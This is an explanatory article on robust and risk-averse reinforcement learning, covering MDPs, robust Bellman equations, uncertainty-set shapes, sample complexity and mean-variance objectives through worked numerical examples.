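# Robustness in reinforcement learning and how it differs from risk aversion

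## What can go wrong when an agent maximises expected return?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns from experience which actions earn it the most reward. The agent usually tries to maximise its expected return, which is the total reward of one run averaged over all the ways the run could go. It can still perform poorly, either because it computed the average from a wrong model of the environment or because the model was right but a particular run went badly. Robust reinforcement learning addresses the first problem, and risk-averse reinforcement learning addresses the second. Both make an agent more cautious, which is one reason people confuse them.

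### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, set out in its usual form. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and pays a reward r(s, a, s′), which is just a number. The transition kernel P lists the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of one run is then

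G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

G is random, because the transitions are. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and for the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over s′.

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average discounted value of the states that action could lead to. V appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm can start from any guess for V and repeatedly update it by computing the right-hand side. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true values.

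Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides, uses a farm as the example. The state is the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to use and how much, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. Here is a stripped-down version with invented figures, where each step is a season and γ is 0.9. A healthy field earns 10 every season for good, so it is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. In an infested field the farmer has two options. Switching to a resistant crop earns 7 every season and is worth 70. Spraying loses 1 this season and, if the weather is kind, clears the pest permanently. Say the chance of that is one half. If it fails, the farmer sprays again next season. The Bellman equation for spraying reads

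V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × V),

which gives V = 80. Eighty beats seventy, so the farmer sprays.

### Bad luck and bad models

Even if every figure in that calculation is correct, the farmer never receives exactly 80. The return is 89 if the first spraying works, 79.1 if the second does, and 70.2 if the third does. One time in eight, the first three sprayings all fail. The return then cannot exceed 62.2, and the farmer would have done better with the resistant crop. This variation in returns comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is the chance that remains in the environment however well the agent knows it.

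Now suppose instead that the local pest has grown resistant, and spraying works only one time in five. Replacing 0.5 with 0.2 in the equation lowers the value of spraying to about 61. The farmer sprayed because the computed value was 80, and will average 61 when another option would have averaged 70. Uncertainty about which model is true is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

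Petrik classifies the farm's uncertainties the same way, with the weather as aleatoric and the pest's response to the pesticide as epistemic. The farm is also a difficult case because one run takes a year, there is no reliable simulator, and a crop failure can be catastrophic. Petrik also plots three policies that have the same expected profit for the season, $1,000, but very different spreads of possible profits. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer any one of them.

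One event can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether this season's spraying works is a matter of chance, while how often spraying works in general is a fact the farmer doesn't know. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes this as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty, and uses a car as a clearer example of each kind. If the car is pushed many times with the same force, it will not reach quite the same speed each time, because of chance. If its owner knows only that it weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and weighing the car would remove it.

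A Bayesian could put a probability on each model, average over them, and treat everything as chance. This doesn't affect the odds for a single decision, but it can understate the risk of repeated failure. If the farmer thinks success rates of one half and one fifth are equally likely, a single spraying has a 35% chance of working. If the chance were known to be 35% each season, the probability of three failures in a row would be about 27%. With the two models, it is about 32%, because a resistant pest is resistant every year, so failures that come from a wrong model tend to occur together. Badings and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that, with no information about which weights are more likely, there is no logical justification for treating the car's mass as a random draw.

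### Why each danger has its own remedy

*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) separates the "internal" variance of an MDP, which comes from chance, from its "parametric" variance, which comes from estimating the model. Its data covered about 1.72 million customers of a catalogue firm that had to decide, at each mailing, who should get a catalogue. Whether one customer buys is largely chance, which averages out over a million customers, but errors in the estimated buying probabilities remain because the firm applies the same estimates to everyone.

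The error was sizeable. In a longer treatment, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) split the records into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated a separate model from each part. They computed the long-run profit per customer under the firm's existing mailing policy. The full data gave $28.54, and the 95% interval across the parts ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a width of roughly 14% of the full-data figure. More data reduced the error slowly. In the 2004 results, 25 times as many transactions cut the relative error only from 6.4% to 2.9%.

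Those figures are for a fixed policy. Optimising makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose values have been overestimated. The 2007 paper gives an example with two actions that are both worth zero. If each value is estimated from noisy data and the action with the higher estimate is chosen, that estimate will on average be above zero. Similarly, the farmer chose the pesticide because its value was overestimated, whereas a large enough underestimate would have led to the resistant crop, which does return the estimated 70. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that even minor model errors can accumulate, so that a policy that does well in the estimated model fails catastrophically in use. The robust remedy is to choose a policy that performs well across a set of plausible models rather than rely on a single estimate.

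Bad luck hardly matters to the catalogue firm, but it matters a great deal to someone who gets only one draw, such as the holder of a single financial portfolio (Mannor and colleagues' example) or a farm that one failed harvest would bankrupt. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

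Part of the trouble there is the scoring, though. The 89 points cover one trip and leave out the deliveries that a destroyed robot can never make. If the score includes those deliveries and the robot is due to make 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total, so an agent that plans over this longer horizon would choose it even with no aversion to risk.

In a second example from Baumann and colleagues, a player bets on a fair coin, winning 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round if the player stakes everything, so an agent that maximises expected return stakes everything. But the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, and ten simulated players all finished near zero. The average describes almost no player's experience, even though the model is exact and the horizon is complete. Risk-averse methods address this by changing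 the target, for instance by penalising variance or by maximising the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

Risk aversion does not protect an agent from errors in its estimate of the risk. In an experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), agents had to plan a drive using a fixed set of past data. The short route had a higher average return than a safe detour, but it crossed three hazard cells and ended in a crash on about 27% of drives. A risk-averse agent that knew this would avoid the short route. But the agent that optimised CVaR under its single best estimate of the hazard acted unsafely while the data contained too few visits to those cells. If the data contain no crashes, the best estimate of the crash probability is zero, so the agent predicts no crashes to avoid. A second agent with the same risk objective used a set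 of plausible crash probabilities and acted safely throughout.

### One vocabulary for two dangers

Researchers have used each of the terms "safe", "robust", "risk-sensitive" and "worst case" for both dangers. The most instructive example is the classification in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). The survey defines safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning to maximise expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints is important. It divides methods into those that change how the agent explores while it learns, for example through a teacher's advice, and those that change what the agent optimises. It sorts the second group by the mathematical form of the objective. The right-hand column below sorts the same methods by danger, so its groups differ from the survey's.

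| Group in the 2015 classification | What the agent maximises | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, inherent uncertainty | Return of the worst run that can occur | Bad luck |
| Worst case, parameter uncertainty | Expected return under the worst model in a set | Wrong model |
| Risk-sensitive | Expected return adjusted for variance or for the chance of an error state | Bad luck |
| Constrained | Expected return within set limits | Either, depending on the limit |
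| Other criteria, mostly from finance | Value at risk and similar measures | Mostly bad luck |

"Worst case" can thus mean the minimum over random outcomes or the minimum over possible models. García and Fernández illustrate the first with an example from Matthias Heger, in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310 (both plus the same small term). In the worst run, the first policy's total reward is 44, while the second's is still 310. Every probability is known exactly, so the low total comes from chance and not from model error. The example therefore belongs with the risk-sensitive group, which the classification puts under a separate heading. García and Fernández also use "return" for the expected sum of rewards, whereas Petrik, and Badings and colleagues, use it for the random sum itself.

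Ten more years of work have not settled how researchers use these terms. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) focuses on constraints and mentions risk-sensitive methods only briefly, whereas Petrik uses "safe" to cover both risk aversion and robustness. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) uses "robustness" to mean protection against the kind of ruin the coin player suffers despite having a perfect model. Su describes robust control as extreme risk aversion. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, lists a method with "risk-sensitive" targets among its robust algorithms. This classification has some justification, because the method applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the transition model.

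Carelessness explains only some of this. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) treats robustness and risk aversion as clearly distinct, but in the same passage cites results that make them equivalent under certain conditions. Where such a result holds, the same policy can be described as robust or risk-averse. To see when that happens, we need to define both terms. A robust agent maximises expected return under the worst model in a plausible set. A risk-averse agent works with a single model and, instead of expected return, maximises a measure that penalises a policy for the spread, or for the bad tail, of its return.

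## What does a robust Markov decision process guarantee?

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces the single transition kernel P with an uncertainty set U, which contains every kernel the agent treats as possible. The agent then looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over P in U of E[G | π, P],

where G is the return. For each policy, the minimum picks out the model in U under which that policy earns least on average. The maximum then selects the policy whose worst average is highest, and that highest worst average is the robust value. If the true model is in U, the policy's expected return is at least the robust value. If the true model is outside U, there is no guarantee.

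*Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a summer-school tutorial (Petrik, 2019), traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Scarf on managing inventories. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the modern form in 2005. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), most earlier models bounded the transition probabilities with linear constraints, which required solving a linear program at every iteration and often produced overly cautious policies. The 2005 papers introduced sets of distributions with a better statistical basis, such as all those within some distance of an estimate, and extended value iteration to them.

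### A machine that might be fragile

Suppose a factory can run a machine hard or gently. Running it hard earns 10 a step, and the machine breaks after each step with probability 0.1. Running it gently earns 7, with a break probability of 0.05. A broken machine earns nothing from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of always running it hard satisfies

V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

because the machine survives each step with probability 0.9, so V is 52.6. For running it gently the equation is V = 7 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, which gives 48.3. An agent that trusts these figures runs the machine hard.

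Suppose the factory has little experience of running the machine hard, and the break probability could be anything from 0 to 0.2. More breakdowns mean less income, so the worst model has a break probability of 0.2. Under that model, the value of running the machine hard is 10 / (1 − 0.72) = 35.7. The factory knows the gentle setting well, so that value stays at 48.3, and the robust agent runs the machine gently. This is worth about 4 less than running it hard if the nominal model is right, and about 13 more if the worst model is. The two policies have equal value at a break probability of about 0.119, so even a range of 0.08 to 0.12 would have changed the decision.

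The 48.3 is still an average. In about 23% of runs, the gently run machine breaks within five steps, and the return is then at most 28.7. The robust agent does not guard against these low returns, because it averages over chance within each model, as an ordinary agent does. If the factory knew that the break probability under hard running was 0.1, U would contain only one model, and the robust agent would run the machine hard however much the returns varied.

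### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing every policy under every model is impractical for all but tiny problems, but the problem often breaks into single steps, as an ordinary MDP does. The reason is easier to see if we treat the minimum as the move of an opponent, called the adversary or "nature", who knows the agent's policy and picks the model.

Say the agent takes action a in state s. The adversary has to choose the probabilities of the next state, and also the probabilities that will apply everywhere else. If these choices are independent of each other, the adversary can deal with the later ones first and make each next state s′ worth as little as possible, which is its robust value V(s′). This can only help the adversary. The expected return is a weighted sum of next-state values, and since the weights are probabilities and never negative, lowering any value lowers the sum. That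 leaves only the choice of weights:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over s′.

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that U allows for that state and action. Compared with the ordinary Bellman equation, the only new element is the minimum. For a working machine the equation reads

V = max(10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V, 7 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V).

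Its solution is 48.3. At that value the gentle option is worth 48.3 and the hard option, even for a single step, only 44.8.

Value iteration still converges because discounting shrinks the largest error at every update. Taking the smallest of several weighted averages, instead of a single one, cannot increase that error.

### Why the uncertainty must separate

The derivation assumed that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. This assumption is called state-action rectangularity because the adversary's full set of choices is a product of smaller sets, one for each state and action, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

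In practice, the uncertainties in different states are often linked. In Petrik's pest-control problem, one growth model with two unknown parameters determines how the pest population changes at every level. A rectangular set would let the pest multiply quickly at a population of 20 and slowly at 21, which no real pest would do. Such impossible combinations make the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose a job must pass two stages, and its chances of passing them are x and 1 − x for some x between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest possible chance of passing both is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A rectangular set lets the adversary pick 0.1 for both stages, which gives 0.01. The guarantee remains valid, since a larger set can only lower the worst case, but the guaranteed chance is a ninth of what it could be.

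Researchers accept this because the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity, which means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of difficult problems. Ou and Bi prove this using satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables makes every clause in a formula true. Each clause becomes a state, and the values of its variables determine the transitions out of it. A variable must have the same value in every clause where it appears, so transitions in different states depend on one another, and solving the robust MDP means solving the satisfiability problem. Rectangularity removes this dependence, as if each clause could use its own copy of the variables. The problem then becomes easy, because one can satisfy the clauses one at a time.

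A weaker assumption, state rectangularity, keeps the uncertainty independent between states but allows it to be linked between actions in the same state. It then matters whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, gives an example with two actions that each pay either 50 or 100. The first pays 50 with probability x, the second pays 100 with probability x, and x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary that sees the action can always make the lower payoff 90% likely, so the agent expects 55. If the adversary must commit to x beforehand, the agent can choose between the actions with a fair coin and expect 75 whatever x is. The best policy in that case is random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

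The table gives results that Suilen and colleagues attribute to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). They apply when the set of allowed models is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed, and the model stays the same throughout the run.

| Structure of the set | Policy the agent may need | Difficulty of evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
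| State rectangular | Fixed probabilities over actions in each state | Polynomial time |
| Not rectangular | Random, with memory of the whole run | NP-hard |

Researchers have tried to find structures in between. Petrik lists "Lightning does not strike twice", in which Mannor, Mebel and Xu propose capping the number of states where the model can deviate from the nominal one.

### Can the model change during a run?

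The robust objective can fix the adversary's choice for the whole run, which represents a machine that stays weak because it is made from weak steel. It can also allow a new choice at every step, which represents a machine whose break probability seems to drift because it depends on a temperature that nobody records.

Under state-action rectangularity, the two versions have the same robust value. A break probability of 0.2 is the worst choice every time the machine runs hard, so an adversary that could change it would have no reason to. With weaker assumptions, the answer can depend on whether the agent can learn. Suppose the two-action example returns to the start after every payoff, and x can only be 0.1 or 0.9. If x never changes, an agent with a memory can try both actions, see which one usually pays 100, and average close to 95 a round. The robust Bellman equation gives only 75 because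 it doesn't account for learning. If x can change every round, past payoffs don't help predict the next one, and 75 is correct.

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 combinations of what the agent and the adversary can remember, whether the agent can randomise, and the form of the uncertainty set. The robust Bellman equation holds in every state-action rectangular case, and in every state-rectangular case where the set is convex and the agent can randomise. In the example, a convex set would include x = 0.5, at which both actions are worth 75 and there is nothing to learn. The paper's counterexamples, in the remaining cases, depend on the agent learning something about the adversary over time. For an agent with memory facing a fixed model, the paper proposes a policy that learns as it goes and approaches the best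 possible performance as γ approaches 1.

This matters because most robust learning algorithms are built on the Bellman equation. Where the equation does not hold, an algorithm that solves it optimizes for a changing environment when the real one is fixed but unknown.

### The shape of the set

Most sets contain every distribution within a chosen radius of the nominal one, so the designer has to decide how to measure distance. The simplest choice is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Total variation is half of that. With an L1 radius of d, the adversary moves d/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst one. In one of Petrik's examples, the next states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, for an average of 2.6. With a radius of 0.4, the adversary moves the best state's entire 0.2 to the worst state,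 and the average falls to 2.0.

Nothing stops an L1 set from containing transitions that the nominal model rules out, such as a jump from a few pests to a full infestation. Other measures exclude these. The χ² divergence squares each difference in probability and divides it by the nominal probability, so it is infinite for an event that the nominal model calls impossible. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p / p̄), where p̄ is the nominal distribution, does the same. For a KL set of radius δ, the worst expected value is

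max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E[exp(−V / λ)] − λδ,

with the expectation taken under the nominal model. The computer then only has to search for the single number λ rather than for a whole distribution. The term with the logarithm has the form of the entropic risk measure, one of the links between robustness and risk aversion.

The Wasserstein distance between two models weights each bit of probability that has to move by how far it moves between states. If 20 pests become 21 in the nominal model, a model in which they become 22 is close to it, and one in which they become 50 is far away. This suits physical quantities like populations and positions, but someone has to define the distance between two states.

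A radius can be interpreted only alongside the distance measure it uses. For example, raising the machine's break probability from 0.1 to 0.2 is an L1 distance of 0.2, a χ² divergence of 0.11 and a KL divergence of 0.044. A very large radius can also change the problem. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), the robust problem becomes a worst-path problem once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. At that point the adversary can make any possible next state certain, so the agent prepares for the worst luck that could occur, which is much more pessimistic than allowing for errors in the model.

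### The size of the set

Petrik's pest problem shows how much a small error in the model can reduce a policy's return. Here the population ranges from 0 to 50, and there are four pesticides, with stronger ones costing more. The best policy for the nominal model returns $8,820. When Petrik applied the worst noise within an L1 distance of 0.05, which moves at most 2.5 percentage points of probability for each state and action, the same policy's return fell to −$6,725. The drop is large because the noise, though tiny at any one step, pushes in the worst direction at every step.

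Petrik also computed robust policies for two radii and evaluated each policy under three levels of noise. (The tutorial's figures for the same policy differ slightly from slide to slide, which is why the first entry is not $8,820.)

| Radius the policy allows for | Return with no noise | Worst return, noise 0.05 | Worst return, noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary policy) | $8,850 | −$6,725 | −$60,171 |
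| 0.05 | $7,408 | −$25 | −$46,256 |
| 0.4 | −$622 | −$2,485 | −$31,613 |

Allowing for a radius of 0.05 looks worthwhile, since it costs about $1,400 if the model is right and saves about $6,700 in the worst case for that radius. Allowing for 0.4 does not look worthwhile, because that policy loses money even when the nominal model is exactly right, and with noise of 0.05 it does worse than the policy designed for 0.05.

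The form of the uncertainty set matters here as well as its size. In a state-rectangular version, all the pesticides available at a given population share a single noise budget of 0.05. This doesn't help a policy that always uses the same pesticide at that population, because the adversary can use the whole budget on that pesticide. The robust policy for separate budgets therefore has the same worst case, −$27, under both sets. But the best policy for the shared budget has a worst case of $3,942 and a return of $7,306 with no noise. It must choose pesticides at random to achieve this, so that no single error affects every application.

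How large should the radius be? If the errors come from limited data, statistics gives an answer. With n observations of a state and action, S states, A actions and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound in Petrik's tutorial says that the true distribution lies within an L1 distance of

√((2 / n) × log(S × A × 2^S / δ))

of the observed frequencies. Halving the radius takes four times the data, and the bound becomes looser as the number of states grows. It is very demanding. If the pest population takes 51 whole-number values, justifying a radius of 0.05 with 90% confidence would take about 35,000 observations of each action at each population. The farm produces one season of data a year.

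Bayesian methods can give less pessimistic guarantees by using prior knowledge. Petrik compares the two approaches on a single step with three outcomes worth 10, 5 and −1, which occurred 4, 6 and 1 times in 11 trials. The observed average is 6.3. The statistical bound gives an L1 radius of 0.8 and a worst-case average of 2.1. Using a Bayesian method to directly calculate a value that the true average exceeds with 80% probability gives 5.8. This is much less pessimistic because a useful guarantee only requires the worst case over the set to be no better than the truth, even if the set doesn't contain the true model.

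The example also shows the risk of using a less pessimistic bound. Petrik's slide lists the true average as 6.3, but the true probabilities it states (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2) give 5.3. The Bayesian bound of 5.8 is therefore too high, as an 80% bound will sometimes be. The bound of 2.1 is safe, but so low that it is almost useless.

Excess caution can also perpetuate itself. A factory that always runs its machine gently collects no data on running it hard, so the uncertainty that led to the decision never shrinks. Petrik describes robust optimisation as the opposite of exploration, in which agents are optimistic about untried actions to learn about them.

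### What else might differ from the model

Everything so far has concerned transition probabilities. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos et al., 2022) divides robust methods into four kinds according to what the adversary can disturb.

- Transitions. The adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, as in a robust MDP.
- External forces. The adversary pushes on the system, as a gust of wind pushes on a drone. This approach comes from robust control theory, where engineers design a controller to be as insensitive as possible to the worst disturbance.
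- Actions. What the system carries out is a blend of the agent's action and the adversary's, and a mixing parameter sets how much influence the adversary has.
- Observations. The environment behaves normally but the agent sees a distorted version of it. Interest in this kind grew out of the discovery that small changes to an image can mislead a neural network.

A guarantee against one kind of disturbance may not cover another. A policy that is robust to a higher break probability may still fail if the temperature gauge is wrong, because the agent then responds correctly to a state it isn't in. Sometimes, though, a different kind of disturbance can easily be expressed as a change in transition probabilities. For example, an opponent that interferes with the agent's actions changes, from the agent's point of view, the probabilities of what happens next, so a suitable set of transition models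 can represent it.

Rewards can also be uncertain. In Petrik's formulation, the worst-case return is the nominal return minus a penalty, which is the radius of the uncertainty set multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the policy's visits to states and actions are. A policy that relies heavily on a few rewards loses the most return if those rewards are wrong.

### Computing time

Each robust update requires solving a minimisation problem for every state, which can be slow. Petrik timed a single update on an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary Bellman update took 0.04 seconds. With L1 sets and a commercial linear programming solver, the state-action rectangular update took 1.1 minutes and the state-rectangular one took 16.7 minutes, about 25,000 times as long as the ordinary update.

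Algorithms by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann avoid most of that computing time, cutting it to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, by using the fact that the worst distribution differs from the nominal one in a simple way. The gap is narrower still for complete problems. On the largest problem in Petrik's comparison, which had 288 states, their method solved the state-rectangular version in 0.27 seconds, against 0.06 for the ordinary MDP. The general-purpose solver exceeded the 300-second limit on problems with only 72 states.

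Some standard methods for solving ordinary MDPs do not carry over to robust ones. A straightforward version of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, can loop forever on a robust MDP. There is also no known way to write a robust MDP as one linear program, although this is routine for an ordinary MDP.

### How much data a robust policy needs

In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi and colleagues (2023) showed that whether guarding against many models takes more data than learning one depends on the shape of the set of models. "Distributionally robust" here means robust over transition distributions near the nominal one, though some researchers use the phrase for priors over models. They assume a simulator of the nominal model that can produce a sample from any state and action, and measure data by the number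 of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best robust value.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the current results. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, an ordinary MDP needs

S × A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. With total-variation sets of radius σ, the number is

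S × A / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε²),

which is never larger and can be much smaller. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 it is a fiftieth of the ordinary figure. With χ² sets the cost goes the other way: no method can succeed with fewer than about 1 + σ / (1 − γ) times the ordinary number, so at γ = 0.99 and a χ² radius of 1 the robust problem needs roughly a hundred times as much data.

Under total variation, the robust problem needs less data partly because the agent's current state has little effect on its long-run prospects. At every step, the adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ. In an ordinary MDP with γ = 0.99, two states can differ in value by as much as 100, but with σ = 0.5 they can differ by at most 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2. Smaller differences are easier to estimate, but the agent also has less reason to plan ahead.

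Under χ², the difficulty comes from rare events. With a radius of 1, an adversary can raise the probability of an event from 1% to about 11%. But if the event never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the adversary cannot use it, so a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in the worst case. KL sets have a similar weakness. Wang, Bastian and colleagues tightened the bounds for KL sets in November 2026, but for a wide range of radii the number of samples needed still grows as the smallest transition probability p shrinks. When the radius is small enough, an ordinary MDP needs about as many samples. In the worst-path case, the number is proportional to S × A / p, which is roughly enough to see every possible transition at least once.

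Few real problems come with a simulator that can start from any state. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) removes this requirement for total-variation sets. The agent learns from a single continuous run, using a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without building a model. When the run reaches a state whose value is above a certain threshold, the algorithm sometimes records a fixed substitute state instead, so that the recorded outcomes follow the worst-case distribution rather than the nominal one. For a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the method stores 10,000 numbers, one for each state and action, while a table of transition probabilities needs 10 million, one for each state, action and next state. Up to logarithmic factors, the proven sample requirement is no higher than that of ordinary Q-learning.

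## What does a risk-averse objective optimise?

The oldest risk-averse objective, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 for choosing a portfolio of investments, subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected return:

score = E[G] − λ × Var[G].

Here Var[G] is the average squared distance between the return and its mean, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. Alternatively, the agent can maximise E[G] among policies whose variance stays under a cap. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) lists two related objectives. One is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The other is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of a fund's performance, which divides the mean by the standard deviation.

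### Variance of the total or of each step

Some researchers penalise the variance of the whole return, and others penalise the variance of the rewards at individual steps. The two variances can differ greatly. Suppose one machine alternates between earning 0 and 10, while another earns 0 or 10 at each step by the toss of a coin. Both average 5 a step, and in both cases the per-step rewards have a variance of 25. Over ten steps, the alternating machine always earns 50, so its total has zero variance, while the coin-tossing machine's total has a variance of 250.

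Per-step variance depends only on how often each reward occurs, not on the order of the rewards. It suits a power station that has to keep its output steady from hour to hour. An investor who cares about wealth at the end of the year needs the variance of the total reward.

The per-step version is also easier to optimise. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives an algorithm that, after finitely many iterations, finds the best policy for the long-run mean and variance of per-step rewards. The rest of this section is about the whole return.

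### Why the Bellman equation fails for variance

Dynamic programming solves a problem backwards, as the Bellman equation does. It finds the best action for each later state, then uses those values to choose the earlier actions. Matthew Sobel recognised in 1982 that this does not work for variance. The variance of the return is the sum of the average variance that remains after the next state is known and the variance between the mean returns of the different next states. Because of the second term, the best action in one state depends on what the agent would have earned in the others.

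Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give a two-step example in which the variance of the total reward must be zero. The agent can stop with nothing, or accept a coin toss that gives a reward of 0 or 1 and then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. An agent that ignores the result of the toss has to stop, because its total would otherwise vary. If it remembers the result, it can choose 1 after a toss that gave 0, and 0 after a toss that gave 1, so its total is always 1. The best policy therefore depends on past rewards, which is never necessary when maximising expected return in an ordinary MDP.

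After winning the toss, the agent also turns down a free reward of 1 to keep its total from varying. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that, in general, an agent with a variance objective may seek losses later if it has been unexpectedly lucky early on.

Choosing actions at random can also help. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance is capped at 0.5. An agent that must always take the same action can only take the first, so it gets 0. An agent that randomly takes the second action 29% of the time stays within the cap and averages 0.29.

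### How hard the problem is

Finding the best policy under a variance cap is NP-hard, even when every probability is known. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this using the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. They build an MDP in which half of all runs end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state for each number and either adds that number to its return or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if these runs also return 0, so the agent has to choose signs that make the numbers sum to 0. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8 (3 + 5 − 8 = 0), but no known method is fast for every long list of large numbers.

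The only chance event in this MDP is a coin toss at the start, so the difficulty comes from the objective rather than the dynamics. If the rewards are small whole numbers, an algorithm can track every total the agent might have accumulated, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis give such algorithms. But if the policy cannot depend on the accumulated total, the problem is hard even when every reward is 0, 1 or −1.

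Tamar and colleagues show a further obstacle with an example in which an agent twice chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. Without randomising, the agent can get a return of −2, 0 or 2, each with no variance. It can get a mean of 1 only by randomising, which gives a variance of at least 1. The set of achievable means and variances is therefore not convex, meaning that the point halfway between two achievable points may not be achievable. This can trap an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent starts with the policy that takes 1 and then −1. Adding a small probability of taking 1 on the second choice increases the variance penalty more than the mean return, so the algorithm stays at a return of 0, although the agent could get 2 with certainty. The policy gradient methods that Tamar and colleagues propose work in small steps and are guaranteed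 only to reach a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, take a different route for problems with a fixed number of steps. The variance equals the smallest average squared distance between the return and any fixed number y, and the best y is the mean. So

E[G] − λ × Var[G] = max over y of E[G − λ(G − y)²].

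For a fixed y, the right-hand side is an ordinary expectation, so dynamic programming can maximise it if the state includes the reward accumulated so far. The algorithm starts with some y, finds the best policy for it, sets y to that policy's mean return, and repeats. The score never falls, and the process ends at a local optimum.

Xia and Yu prove that the algorithm reaches the global optimum if the states and actions form convex sets and the dynamics and rewards are linear. A standard portfolio problem meets these conditions. In a test with one riskless asset, three risky ones and four periods, the algorithm reached the same solution from five different starting values of y. In their inventory problem, it found only local optima. Given the NP-hardness result, a fast algorithm that always finds the global optimum is unlikely to exist.

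### A lottery ticket that variance rejects

Computing time is a practical objection to variance, but penalising variance can also make an agent reject an option that could never leave it worse off. Suppose an agent is offered a free lottery ticket that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The mean is 5, and both outcomes are 5 away from it, so the variance is 25. With λ = 0.25, the ticket scores 5 − 0.25 × 25 = −1.25. Declining it gives a certain 0, which scores 0, so the agent turns the ticket down.

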